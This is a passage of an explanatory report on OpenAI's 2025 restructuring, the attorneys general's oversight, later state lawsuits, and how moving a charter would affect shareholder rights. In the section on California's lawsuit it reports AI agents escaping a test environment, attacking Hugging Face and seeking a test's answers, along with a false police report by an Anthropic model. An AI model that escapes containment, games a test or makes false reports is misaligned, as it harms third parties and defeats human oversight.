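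Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California opposed the plan, as did charities, unions and Elon Musk, an early donor who was already suing OpenAI. On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for this decision. OpenAI's lawyers also mention talks with both offices and advice from civic leaders.

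Control of the board did not ensure that the mission would come first. Directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's new directors would have no duty to prioritize the mission unless the charter imposed one. The 2019 company's operating agreement had imposed that duty. The two offices negotiated with OpenAI for another five months. California signed its agreement on 27 October. Jennings issued hers on 28 October, and OpenAI completed the restructuring that day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in May 2026 a judge dismissed Musk's lawsuit to undo the change after a jury found that he had sued too late.

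### Why two states had a say

If the directors of an ordinary company breach their duties to its shareholders, a shareholder can sue. A nonprofit like OpenAI has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help may be too numerous or scattered to act. Delaware law therefore makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries. In OpenAI's case, the Delaware Department of Justice concluded, unusually, that Attorney General Jennings represented "all of humanity".

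California's power came from a charity supervision statute that makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets. The statute covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. Delaware had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit because the founders had chartered it there. But the nonprofit operated in California, so moving its charter to Nevada would not have removed it from California's supervision.

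Neither power came from ordinary corporate law. If OpenAI had started as a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic did, its board and shareholders could have reorganised it without asking either official.

The two states' powers might have conflicted. The groups that petitioned Bonta in April 2025 argued that the internal affairs doctrine did not apply, so California did not have to leave the matter to Delaware. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point while talks were going well. As a result, no court has decided whether California could have blocked a restructuring that Delaware accepted. Under the final agreement with California, Delaware law still governs the directors' duties, but disputes over the agreement go to a court in San Francisco.

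### What OpenAI agreed to

The main public text is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which has 28 paragraphs. Delaware issued a "statement of no objection" instead. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph, and the only commitments it lists as unique to California concern OpenAI's headquarters and the nonprofit's charitable assets in the state.

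Neither official formally approved the restructuring. Bonta agreed not to object, on the condition that OpenAI had told him everything material and that the deal was financially fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. He also stated that he was relying solely on information OpenAI had given him.

Some of the terms are in OpenAI Group's charter. Others are only in contracts between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, or in the agreements with the attorneys general.

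| Term | Where it is set out |
|---|---|
| Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them | Charter |
| OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation | Charter |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Charter |
| Foundation must consent to a change of mission, a sale of the company or new shares that vote for directors | Charter |
| Foundation's safety committee must approve certain decisions | Contract |
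| Foundation gets research, models and staff time free of charge | Contract |
| Two Foundation directors stay off OpenAI Group's board | Agreements with both states |
| Most of OpenAI Group's directors are independent | Agreements with both states |
| OpenAI Group reports publicly on its mission every year | Agreements with both states |
| Attorneys general get notice of major changes | Agreements with both states |
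| Headquarters stay in California | Agreement with California |

The charter is the most secure place for a term. Anyone can read it, it binds future directors, and OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the article that contains its mission. The Foundation and OpenAI Group could amend a contract between themselves much more easily, because nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. To guard against this, California requires OpenAI to send it the safety committee's contract and any material amendments. The terms in the last five rows depend mainly on the attorneys general for enforcement. The Foundation is the party to California's agreement, so in several of these terms the Foundation promises what OpenAI Group will do.

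OpenAI must keep publishing the "OpenAI Charter", which, despite its name, is a statement of principles and not the company's certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the document one of the key concessions. However, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) notes that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

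Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI removed all references to safety from the mission statement on its tax form. The agreement with California ties the mission to the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which a tax form cannot change.

### Mission over profit on safety

OpenAI Group's directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues. The charter can impose this rule because Delaware's corporation law lets a charter alter directors' usual powers.

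In the earlier example of a safety delay that would cost $500 million in sales, Anthropic's directors can weigh the lost money against the danger to the public, but OpenAI Group's directors must disregard the loss to shareholders if the decision is about safety.

A director could still argue that losing $500 million would harm the mission by setting back research and letting a less careful rival move ahead. The OpenAI Charter states that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, and OpenAI's lawyers used the same reasoning to defend the restructuring. The director's argument may sometimes be true, and a court would find it hard to tell whether the director sincerely believed it. The rule excludes the most openly commercial reasoning, but directors can restate much of the rest as concern for the mission.

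The rule's scope is also uncertain. It covers everything members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee do in that role, but the public documents do not define "safety and security issues". Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where commercial interests can also conflict with the mission. On matters the rule does not cover, directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

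The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not OpenAI Group. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract gives the committee "an effective approval right" over safety decisions, in the words of the agreement with California. On paper this is a stronger check than any held by Anthropic's trust, which has no authority over individual releases and must act through the directors it elects.

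The committee needs to learn of a problem in time to act on it, and its members are part-time directors. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, can attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive. A written consent that the nonprofit's board adopted in September 2024 sets out the committee's powers in full, but it is not public.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

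The Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors at any time. However, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, every Foundation director except Kolter initially sat on OpenAI Group's board too. The Foundation's directors are therefore mostly judging their own conduct when they consider whether that board has neglected the mission.

The attorneys general tried to reduce this problem in three ways. They required Kolter to stay off OpenAI Group's board as long as he chairs the safety committee, and they gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who isn't on that board. The Foundation met that deadline by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano in September 2026. The highly critical *OpenAI Report Card* counts nine of the Foundation's eleven directors on both boards after his appointment. Directors on both boards must also attend yearly training on the different duties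 of each role, given by OpenAI Group's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee whom Obsolete quotes, thinks the overlap between the boards of the Foundation and OpenAI Group matters less than it seems, because the Foundation's directors owe a legal duty to the mission and the attorneys general can enforce it. That is an advantage over a public benefit corporation with no charity behind it. But the attorneys general would need evidence that a director had put OpenAI Group ahead of the mission, and a director who sits on both boards rarely has to say which one they are acting for.

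Most of OpenAI Group's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete points out that the board counted three directors as independent although they run businesses that buy from OpenAI or stand to gain from its growth.

### Notice, and staying in California

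The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in OpenAI Group's control or mission, or to a cut in the Foundation's special rights. The notice gives them time to go to court, but they have no veto. California can hire experts to examine the proposal at the Foundation's expense. Senior staff from OpenAI Group must also meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee must be available twice a year.

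OpenAI promised California that the Foundation and OpenAI Group would keep their headquarters there. The promise is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law and to the Foundation's ability to advance the mission, so OpenAI could leave if its boards concluded that the mission required it. It would have to give 21 days' notice first.

The promise covers where OpenAI has its offices, not where it is incorporated. California's agreement does not specifically require OpenAI Group to remain a Delaware company, and the commitments that Delaware's Department of Justice listed do not include staying incorporated there.

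### Who owns OpenAI Group, and who controls it

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, which carries the sole right to appoint directors. Fortune confuses control with ownership when it describes the Foundation as having given up 74% of the control.

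Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, warns investors that the Foundation could sell its whole 26% and still control the board. (Anthropic's Class N shares, which normally carry no vote, have only the name in common.)

The Foundation's ordinary shares still help it keep that control. Shareholders can remove an OpenAI Group director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement. If every share has one vote, shareholders other than the Foundation had 74% of the votes at closing, so removing a director would have taken about 90% of their votes (66.7 ÷ 74). They could not have reached two thirds without Microsoft, since the rest had only 47% of all votes. If the Foundation sold its shares, the buyers could also vote against its directors, and two thirds of the outside shareholders' votes would be enough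 to remove them.

Shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. Shareholders therefore cannot take over the board by removing directors, but they could pressure a director who seemed too willing to sacrifice profit.

The Foundation keeps these powers only as long as it holds the Class N shares, and its board may decide to give up those shares. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a public share sale. Underwriters or investors might ask for a more conventional structure, and the Foundation's board and the company's board have most of their members in common. Giving up the shares would probably count as a change of control, which would require notice to the attorneys general.

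### What the nonprofit gained and lost

The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits. In exchange, the Foundation received its 26% stake in OpenAI Group and a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the company's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation could receive under the warrant.

Whether this was a good exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Not For Private Gain cites a 2023 report that the nonprofit had about 2% of the old company, plus the right to all profits above the caps. The details of the caps are secret, so suppose that investors and employees would have received 98% of the first $3 trillion of profits, and the nonprofit would have received the other 2% and all later profits.

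| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share with caps | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $4 trillion | $1.06 trillion | $1.04 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $7.06 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these invented figures, the Foundation does much better under the new arrangement if profits stay below about $4 trillion, and much worse if they go far beyond that. The warrant would narrow the gap in the last row by an unknown amount. No company has ever paid out such sums, but OpenAI's founders adopted the caps in case AGI proved that valuable.

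Obsolete infers from the effort to remove the caps that investors saw a real chance of reaching them. Sam Altman instead said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. He may be right about the industry, but a company that never reaches its caps loses little by keeping them. OpenAI's better argument is that investors disliked the complexity.

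The Foundation did gain money it could use sooner. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $140.2 billion in OpenAI Group stock and rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The wealth also creates a conflict of interest. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards the Foundation for rapid growth, which could bias its safety committee against delay.

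The nonprofit also lost the power, in principle, to decide not to sell AGI, and money does not replace that power. OpenAI had previously reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. The nonprofit can now intervene only by halting releases on safety grounds or by replacing directors.

### How each side judged the outcome

OpenAI calls the new structure the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. Jennings stressed that it puts safety first. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta singled out three gains: OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California.

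Not For Private Gain judged the result contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. The group had campaigned against the restructuring, so its view that the result was an improvement deserves weight. Under the December 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have had only a minority shareholder's power over OpenAI, and the attorneys general would have lost nearly all their oversight of the business.

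The consumer group Public Citizen was harsher, asking both officials in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* to reject the plan and arguing that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit since at least November 2023. The group's co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. This is too strong, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023. But he was back within days, which supports Weissman's broader point that the nonprofit's legal power had not given it practical control. The new agreements strengthen that legal power but do less to address the dependence on staff and investors that defeated the board in 2023.

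The two groups also used different standards. Not For Private Gain compared the outcome mainly with OpenAI's first plan, which makes it look good, while Public Citizen compared it with what a charity should be, which makes it look poor.

### Seller of charters or guardian of charity

The final terms restrict OpenAI's managers well beyond what Delaware's public benefit corporation statute requires. If Delaware had acted purely as a seller of charters, it would have accepted the December 2024 plan, which OpenAI's managers and investors wanted. Jennings, the state's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024, when the plan had only been reported in the news. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser, and took more than a year to decide.

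OpenAI's own taxes gave Delaware little reason to be lenient, because no single company pays more than a tiny share of the state's franchise tax revenue. Delaware's reputation with other companies mattered more. The state had passed SB 21 only seven months earlier to stop companies from leaving, and blocking the restructuring of one of the world's most valuable start-ups would have attracted a lot of attention.

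Jennings's office set the terms of the agreement, and other Delaware politicians publicly welcomed it as good for the state's charter business. In *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025), Matt Meyer called the public benefit corporation "a cutting-edge Delaware entity" and said he was proud that OpenAI would keep its corporate home in the state. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), the senator said the deal reinforced Delaware's position at the forefront of corporate governance.

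California is a useful comparison because it had no stake in Delaware's charter business. If that business had made Jennings lenient, California would probably have secured tougher protections for the mission. The two states' terms are nearly the same, which is moderate evidence that it did not. The evidence is no stronger because the two offices worked together, and either may have kept the other from demanding more. California also had its own commercial interest in OpenAI's jobs and taxes. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives discussed leaving the state, although Altman said he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to do so.

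California was the state that bargained over location. The first term of its agreement is OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters there, and the agreement refers to thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. In this case, California behaved more like a competitor for business than Delaware, where OpenAI is chartered.

Stricter attorneys general might still have demanded more, such as a mostly separate board or a duty to put the mission first in every decision. Obsolete argues that the law allowed the restructuring only if it served the mission better than the old structure, and suggests that politics decided the matter, since both attorneys general are elected. OpenAI argued that without more capital it would fall behind companies with no charitable mission. If that was true, blocking the restructuring could also have harmed the mission. Outsiders could not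 easily check the claim, and OpenAI's investors had helped make it true by attaching conditions to their funding.

On balance, Jennings protected the interests of OpenAI's beneficiaries but was willing to settle. Her conduct does not fit Cary's picture of a state that gives managers whatever they ask for, but it is a poor test of his theory because he was writing about the legislators and judges who make corporate law. Jennings was using a power over charities that she would have had even if Delaware earned nothing from charters. OpenAI's beneficiaries had a public official to bargain for them because its founders had chosen a nonprofit in 2015. Delaware's statute provides no such representative for the people an ordinary public benefit corporation is meant to help.

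## What attorneys general can enforce, and what they have done since

In the year or so after OpenAI restructured, 42 state attorneys general joined an investigation of the company and at least ten states sued it. The lawsuits rest mainly on consumer and public-nuisance law, which would apply to OpenAI wherever it was chartered and even if it had never been a charity.

### Four sources of power

An attorney general can act against an AI developer by overseeing charitable assets, enforcing an agreement the developer has signed, enforcing the state's consumer and public-safety laws, or asking a court to revoke the developer's charter.

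| Power | Who holds it over OpenAI | Would reincorporation end it? | Does it reach Anthropic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of charities | Delaware and California | Delaware's probably, if the Foundation itself moved; California's would continue | Not in the same way |
| The 2025 agreements | Delaware and California | California's would continue until both sides agreed in writing to end it | No |
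| Consumer and public-safety law | Any state where OpenAI does business or causes harm | No | Yes |
| Revoking the charter | Delaware | Yes, though the new state may have a similar power | Yes, in Delaware |

Reincorporating OpenAI Group would not affect attorneys general's powers over charities, because those powers cover the Foundation, which is a separate corporation. They can be broad. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re OpenAI's Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that Attorney General Rob Bonta of California could have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits.

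The agreement with the California Department of Justice sets no penalty for a breach, so Bonta would probably have to ask a judge to order the Foundation to comply. If he learned that OpenAI had concealed something important in 2025, he could also argue that his conditional promise not to object to the restructuring no longer binds him. But a judge might hesitate to undo a restructuring that investors had relied on.

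Delaware's corporation statute lets the Court of Chancery revoke the charter of a company that abuses its corporate powers, and makes the attorney general responsible for bringing the case. California cannot revoke a Delaware charter. Delaware is very unlikely to revoke OpenAI Group's charter, because that would hurt employees, shareholders and the Foundation, whose wealth is nearly all in OpenAI Group's stock.

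### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

Florida was the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the lawsuit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. The defendants are five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's office wants to hold Altman personally liable for harm to Floridians, and no charter clause can protect him from those claims.

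Ten days later, news broke of the investigation by 42 attorneys general. New York served a subpoena the next day, demanding records on advertising, user engagement, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies. OpenAI had just filed confidentially to go public, after investors had valued it at $852 billion (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The timing gave the states some leverage, because a company selling shares to the public has to disclose serious legal risks. OpenAI said it was cooperating. The subjects New York listed are typical of a consumer-protection inquiry and have little to do with whether the Foundation controls the business.

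Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to seem compassionate, so that people would trust it and use it more, and that it then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That demand goes far beyond the design of a chatbot, and judges may be reluctant to grant it under a consumer statute. But a state with no connection to OpenAI's charter can at least ask a court to limit the company's research.

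Seven of the eight states have Republican attorneys general, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), while Bonta and Attorney General Kathy Jennings of Delaware are Democrats. Concern about OpenAI therefore crosses party lines, but far fewer attorneys general joined this suit than the 42 who sued Meta in 2023.

Bonta and Jennings opened their own investigations after an accident in OpenAI's research. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental models escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets and appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

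Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that the Delaware Department of Justice had then served its own subpoena. Jennings could ask whether OpenAI misled consumers, as any state could. She could also ask whether the Foundation's directors had neglected the mission, which only Delaware and California have the charity powers to pursue.

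The subpoena is some evidence that charter revenue has not made Jennings unwilling to investigate a prominent Delaware company. The evidence is limited because California had acted first and a subpoena is much less likely to alarm other companies than a lawsuit against OpenAI's directors would be.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two statutes. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

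Neither statute is a charity law, and Bonta can use both without relying on the 2025 agreement. His introduction to the complaint does not mention the agreement, though he could still offer it as evidence of what OpenAI had promised.

In the deception claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He says it actually deliberately removed safeguards from those models, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI also admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

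In his nuisance claim, Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer, and that these people should not have to pay to protect themselves. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said. California courts have applied nuisance law to manufacturers before, notably in a 2017 decision against companies that promoted lead paint knowing it was dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because the paint companies meant their product to reach people's homes, while OpenAI meant its experimental agents to stay in a test environment.

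OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His reply supports applying the same rules to OpenAI's competitors, but it would not be a defence to the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also watching whether the rest of the industry complies with consumer, data security, privacy and other state laws, according to Shopifreaks' summary of a Politico report, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

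The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a violation by each defendant for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and a judge to order changes to them. Such an order could affect OpenAI's research more than a fine would.

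The 2025 agreement would have been a weaker basis for the case. Its main safety rule restricts what directors may consider in making decisions, so Bonta would have needed evidence of their reasoning. The failures he describes are mostly in how OpenAI ran and monitored its tests, which the directors may never have voted on. The Foundation's safety committee oversees development as well as releases, but its clearest power is to halt a release, and OpenAI had not released these models.

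The agreement should at least have helped Bonta find out what was going wrong, because OpenAI promised to meet his office regularly and give it timely information about its operations. He alleges that OpenAI instead answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. If he is right, the promise has done little to get him information when sharing it could hurt OpenAI.

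### One year under the 2025 agreement

Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026, giving it a second director who is not on OpenAI Group's board seven weeks before the one-year deadline. In July the Foundation had appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who also joined OpenAI Group's board, so the two boards still overlap heavily.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, published by critics, concluded that the Foundation had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It noted that Christiano was appointed just over a month after the Hugging Face attack made headlines, and suggested that public relations might explain the timing. He is nevertheless a useful addition, because someone who understands the research is more likely to notice when staff play down a risk. The boards overlap mostly because the attorneys general agreed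 to terms that called for only one director, besides the chair of the safety committee, who does not sit on both.

The report card is harsher about safety. OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face attack. The critics doubt that the Foundation has staffed and funded its safety committee properly, which they say the agreement requires, but California's agreement contains no such term. The closest term requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides what those are if the two disagree. The Foundation could therefore demand a larger safety staff, but Bonta could not easily sue it for failing to do so.

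Pusateri also answered part of this criticism in his reply to California's suit. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. His statement did not address the overlap between the boards.

The critics also object to OpenAI's deals with companies in which its leaders own shares. About two months after the agreement, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, which makes AI chips. According to the report card, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held Cerebras stock. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the same report card.

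In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI told Bonta that the Cerebras holdings triggered section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. That section sets out how a nonprofit must approve a deal in which its directors have a material financial interest. OpenAI could reply that its for-profit business made the deal, and that the internal affairs doctrine applies because its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation.

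The coalition's other requests are easier to defend. Economic Security Project reports that the coalition asked Bonta to obtain an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the share sale and to check whether the Foundation's structure and its record of keeping the 2025 commitments protect it against conflicts of interest. Bonta can examine both under his charity powers whether or not section 5233 applies.

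### Who else can enforce the mission

Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, came closest to enforcing its mission without an attorney general. His case went to trial, but in May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed it.

A finding about timing does not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises to donors, and it gives other donors little guidance on standing, the right to bring such a case. Musk's claims reached a jury, so a court will not necessarily dismiss a donor's case at the start. But time limits are especially hard on donors when a charity changes in stages, as OpenAI did from 2019. A donor who objects at the first stage may have little harm to show, but may miss the deadline by waiting for the last.

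Musk had also brought Bonta into the case. According to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), Bonta asked to be dismissed under the Eleventh Amendment, which generally prevents private parties from suing a state in federal court. Someone who thinks an attorney general is neglecting a charity can petition the attorney general or campaign against them, but will find it hard to force action through a federal lawsuit.

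The Foundation can enforce its contracts with OpenAI Group and its rights under the company's charter, but nine of its directors would have to act against a company they also direct. OpenAI Group's larger shareholders can sue to enforce its duty to balance the mission with profit, though they may have invested to make money.

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), does not seek to enforce any company's mission. One of the plaintiffs, Public Citizen, had unsuccessfully asked Bonta and Jennings to reject OpenAI's restructuring.

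The nonprofits rely on the same law as Bonta. Unlike an attorney general, though, private plaintiffs must show that an unfair practice cost them money or property, and they cannot collect civil penalties. If a judge decides that the nonprofits suffered no such loss, the case could end without a ruling on whether the developers acted unfairly.

### Elections, staff and companies without a charity

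California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general every four years, and both offices were on the ballot in November 2026. A change of attorney general could affect the 2025 agreement as well as the lawsuit. California's agreement lasts until both sides consent in writing to end it, and its terms do not require court approval. A future attorney general with less interest in OpenAI could release the Foundation from it, or stop asking questions at the regular meetings.

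Elections may also influence which cases attorneys general bring. Voters can easily understand a lawsuit over harm to children, but few will hear whether the Foundation's safety committee has enough staff. Florida and the eight states that sued in October focused on what ChatGPT does to its users. Even California's suit followed an attack that had made international news.

Bonta's complaint against one of the most valuable private companies in the world lists eight lawyers besides him. The Foundation must pay for his outside experts when they review major changes, but not when they check routine safety work. Forty-two attorneys general can reduce this disadvantage in resources by pooling their efforts, but they have to agree on what to investigate.

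Delaware's interest in charter revenue matters most for its attorney general's powers over charities. If Jennings or a successor avoided a consumer lawsuit for fear of driving companies away, the other 49 states could still bring one. But only California could enforce the duties of the Foundation's directors in Delaware's place, and OpenAI might argue in court that California has to leave those duties to Delaware.

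Anthropic has no charitable parent, so no attorney general represents the people it promises to benefit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has no asset comparable to the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group for a state to protect.

Attorneys general can still use consumer and nuisance law against Anthropic. The nonprofits' complaint cites a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. A state could also sue if Anthropic misled people about how safely it tests its models. But deception claims depend on what a company has said, so a developer that makes detailed safety promises is more exposed to them than one that promises nothing. A nuisance claim depends instead on the danger a company creates. If California's courts accept Bonta's nuisance claim, the state could use the same theory against any developer whose agents escape, whatever its charter or public statements.

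## What an AI developer would change by moving its charter

If Anthropic or OpenAI Group moved its charter from Delaware to Texas or Nevada, the move would mainly change what shareholders could demand of directors, officers and controllers, and how easily shareholders could sue them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would continue, because it concerns what the company did, not where it is chartered.

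### Who could approve a move

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, which would have to propose the move. The founders' votes would then decide it, unless the charter requires a larger majority. The trust's directors and the founders would therefore normally have to agree, and public investors could not stop them.

A new Texas or Nevada charter could reproduce all five classes of share. A charter that weakened the trust would probably need more people's consent. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing allowed Class T shares to become ordinary shares only if the trust and a supermajority of several other classes agreed. Employees, whose Class E shares carry votes on certain protections, might be able to block a move that removed one of those protections. Delaware's courts read such clauses narrowly, so a clause that requires consent to a charter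 amendment may not cover a merger with the same effect.

The new charter would also have to repeat less visible safeguards. For example, according to the Reuters report carried by KSL, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission got hold of the Class T share.

At OpenAI Group, the Foundation could block a move because it appoints and removes the directors, but it could not win the shareholder vote alone. If each ordinary share has one vote and the stakes have not changed since the restructuring, the Foundation's 26% and Microsoft's 27% would together make a majority. Without Microsoft, the Foundation would need just over half of the 47% held by employees and other investors.

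The 2025 conditions would not forbid the move, but a new charter that changed the mission or reduced the Foundation's special rights would need the Foundation's consent and notice to the attorneys general. OpenAI would also need to check that the new state's law, like Delaware's, allows a charter to require directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests on safety.

OpenAI might try to renegotiate the conditions first. If its structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, one person Fortune interviewed would not be surprised to see it ask the attorneys general to modify the conditions.

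### The rules in each state

The table compares the rules for a listed company. Most of the Texas and Nevada entries come from comparisons by the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative and Hoggatt and colleagues.

| | Delaware | Texas | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages from directors and officers | Charter may excuse carelessness, but for officers not in derivative suits | Charter may excuse carelessness; statute presumes good faith | Only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law, unless the charter is stricter |
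| Deals with a controller | Approval by an independent committee or the minority protects most deals | Unclear whether the controller must prove fairness | Presumed fair if disinterested directors approve |
| Access to records | Mainly formal documents such as board minutes | Similar, but the company can refuse a shareholder who expects to sue | Financial records only for holders of 15%, and listed companies are generally exempt |
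| Ordinary derivative suits | No minimum holding | Company may require up to 3% of its shares | No minimum holding |
| Suits over the public benefit | 2% of shares, or $2 million if less | Modelled on Delaware's rule | A special proceeding, closed to the general public |

Nevada's protection goes further than the table shows. The SMU initiative cites Nevada Supreme Court decisions from 2020 and 2021 holding that damages from directors and officers are available only under the statute. A shareholder cannot get around it by arguing that a deal was unfair, even if the directors had a personal interest in the deal.

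Texas and Nevada also have no developed equivalent of Delaware's rule that directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, who argues that Twitter's directors could not have turned down Elon Musk's 2022 offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a Delaware PBC can refuse such an offer in order to protect the public. Directors of an ordinary Texas or Nevada company may have similar freedom, but they could also use it to keep their own jobs.

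### The stake a shareholder would need

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at its offer price, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, cautions that this valuation is a press calculation and depends on which shares are counted. If Anthropic moved to Texas and adopted the highest permitted limit on derivative suits, the plaintiffs would need:

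3% × $1.5 trillion = $45 billion of stock

Delaware's threshold for suits over a listed company's public benefit is $2 million. The Texas threshold applies to a different kind of suit, so although it is 22,500 times as large, comparing the two is misleading.

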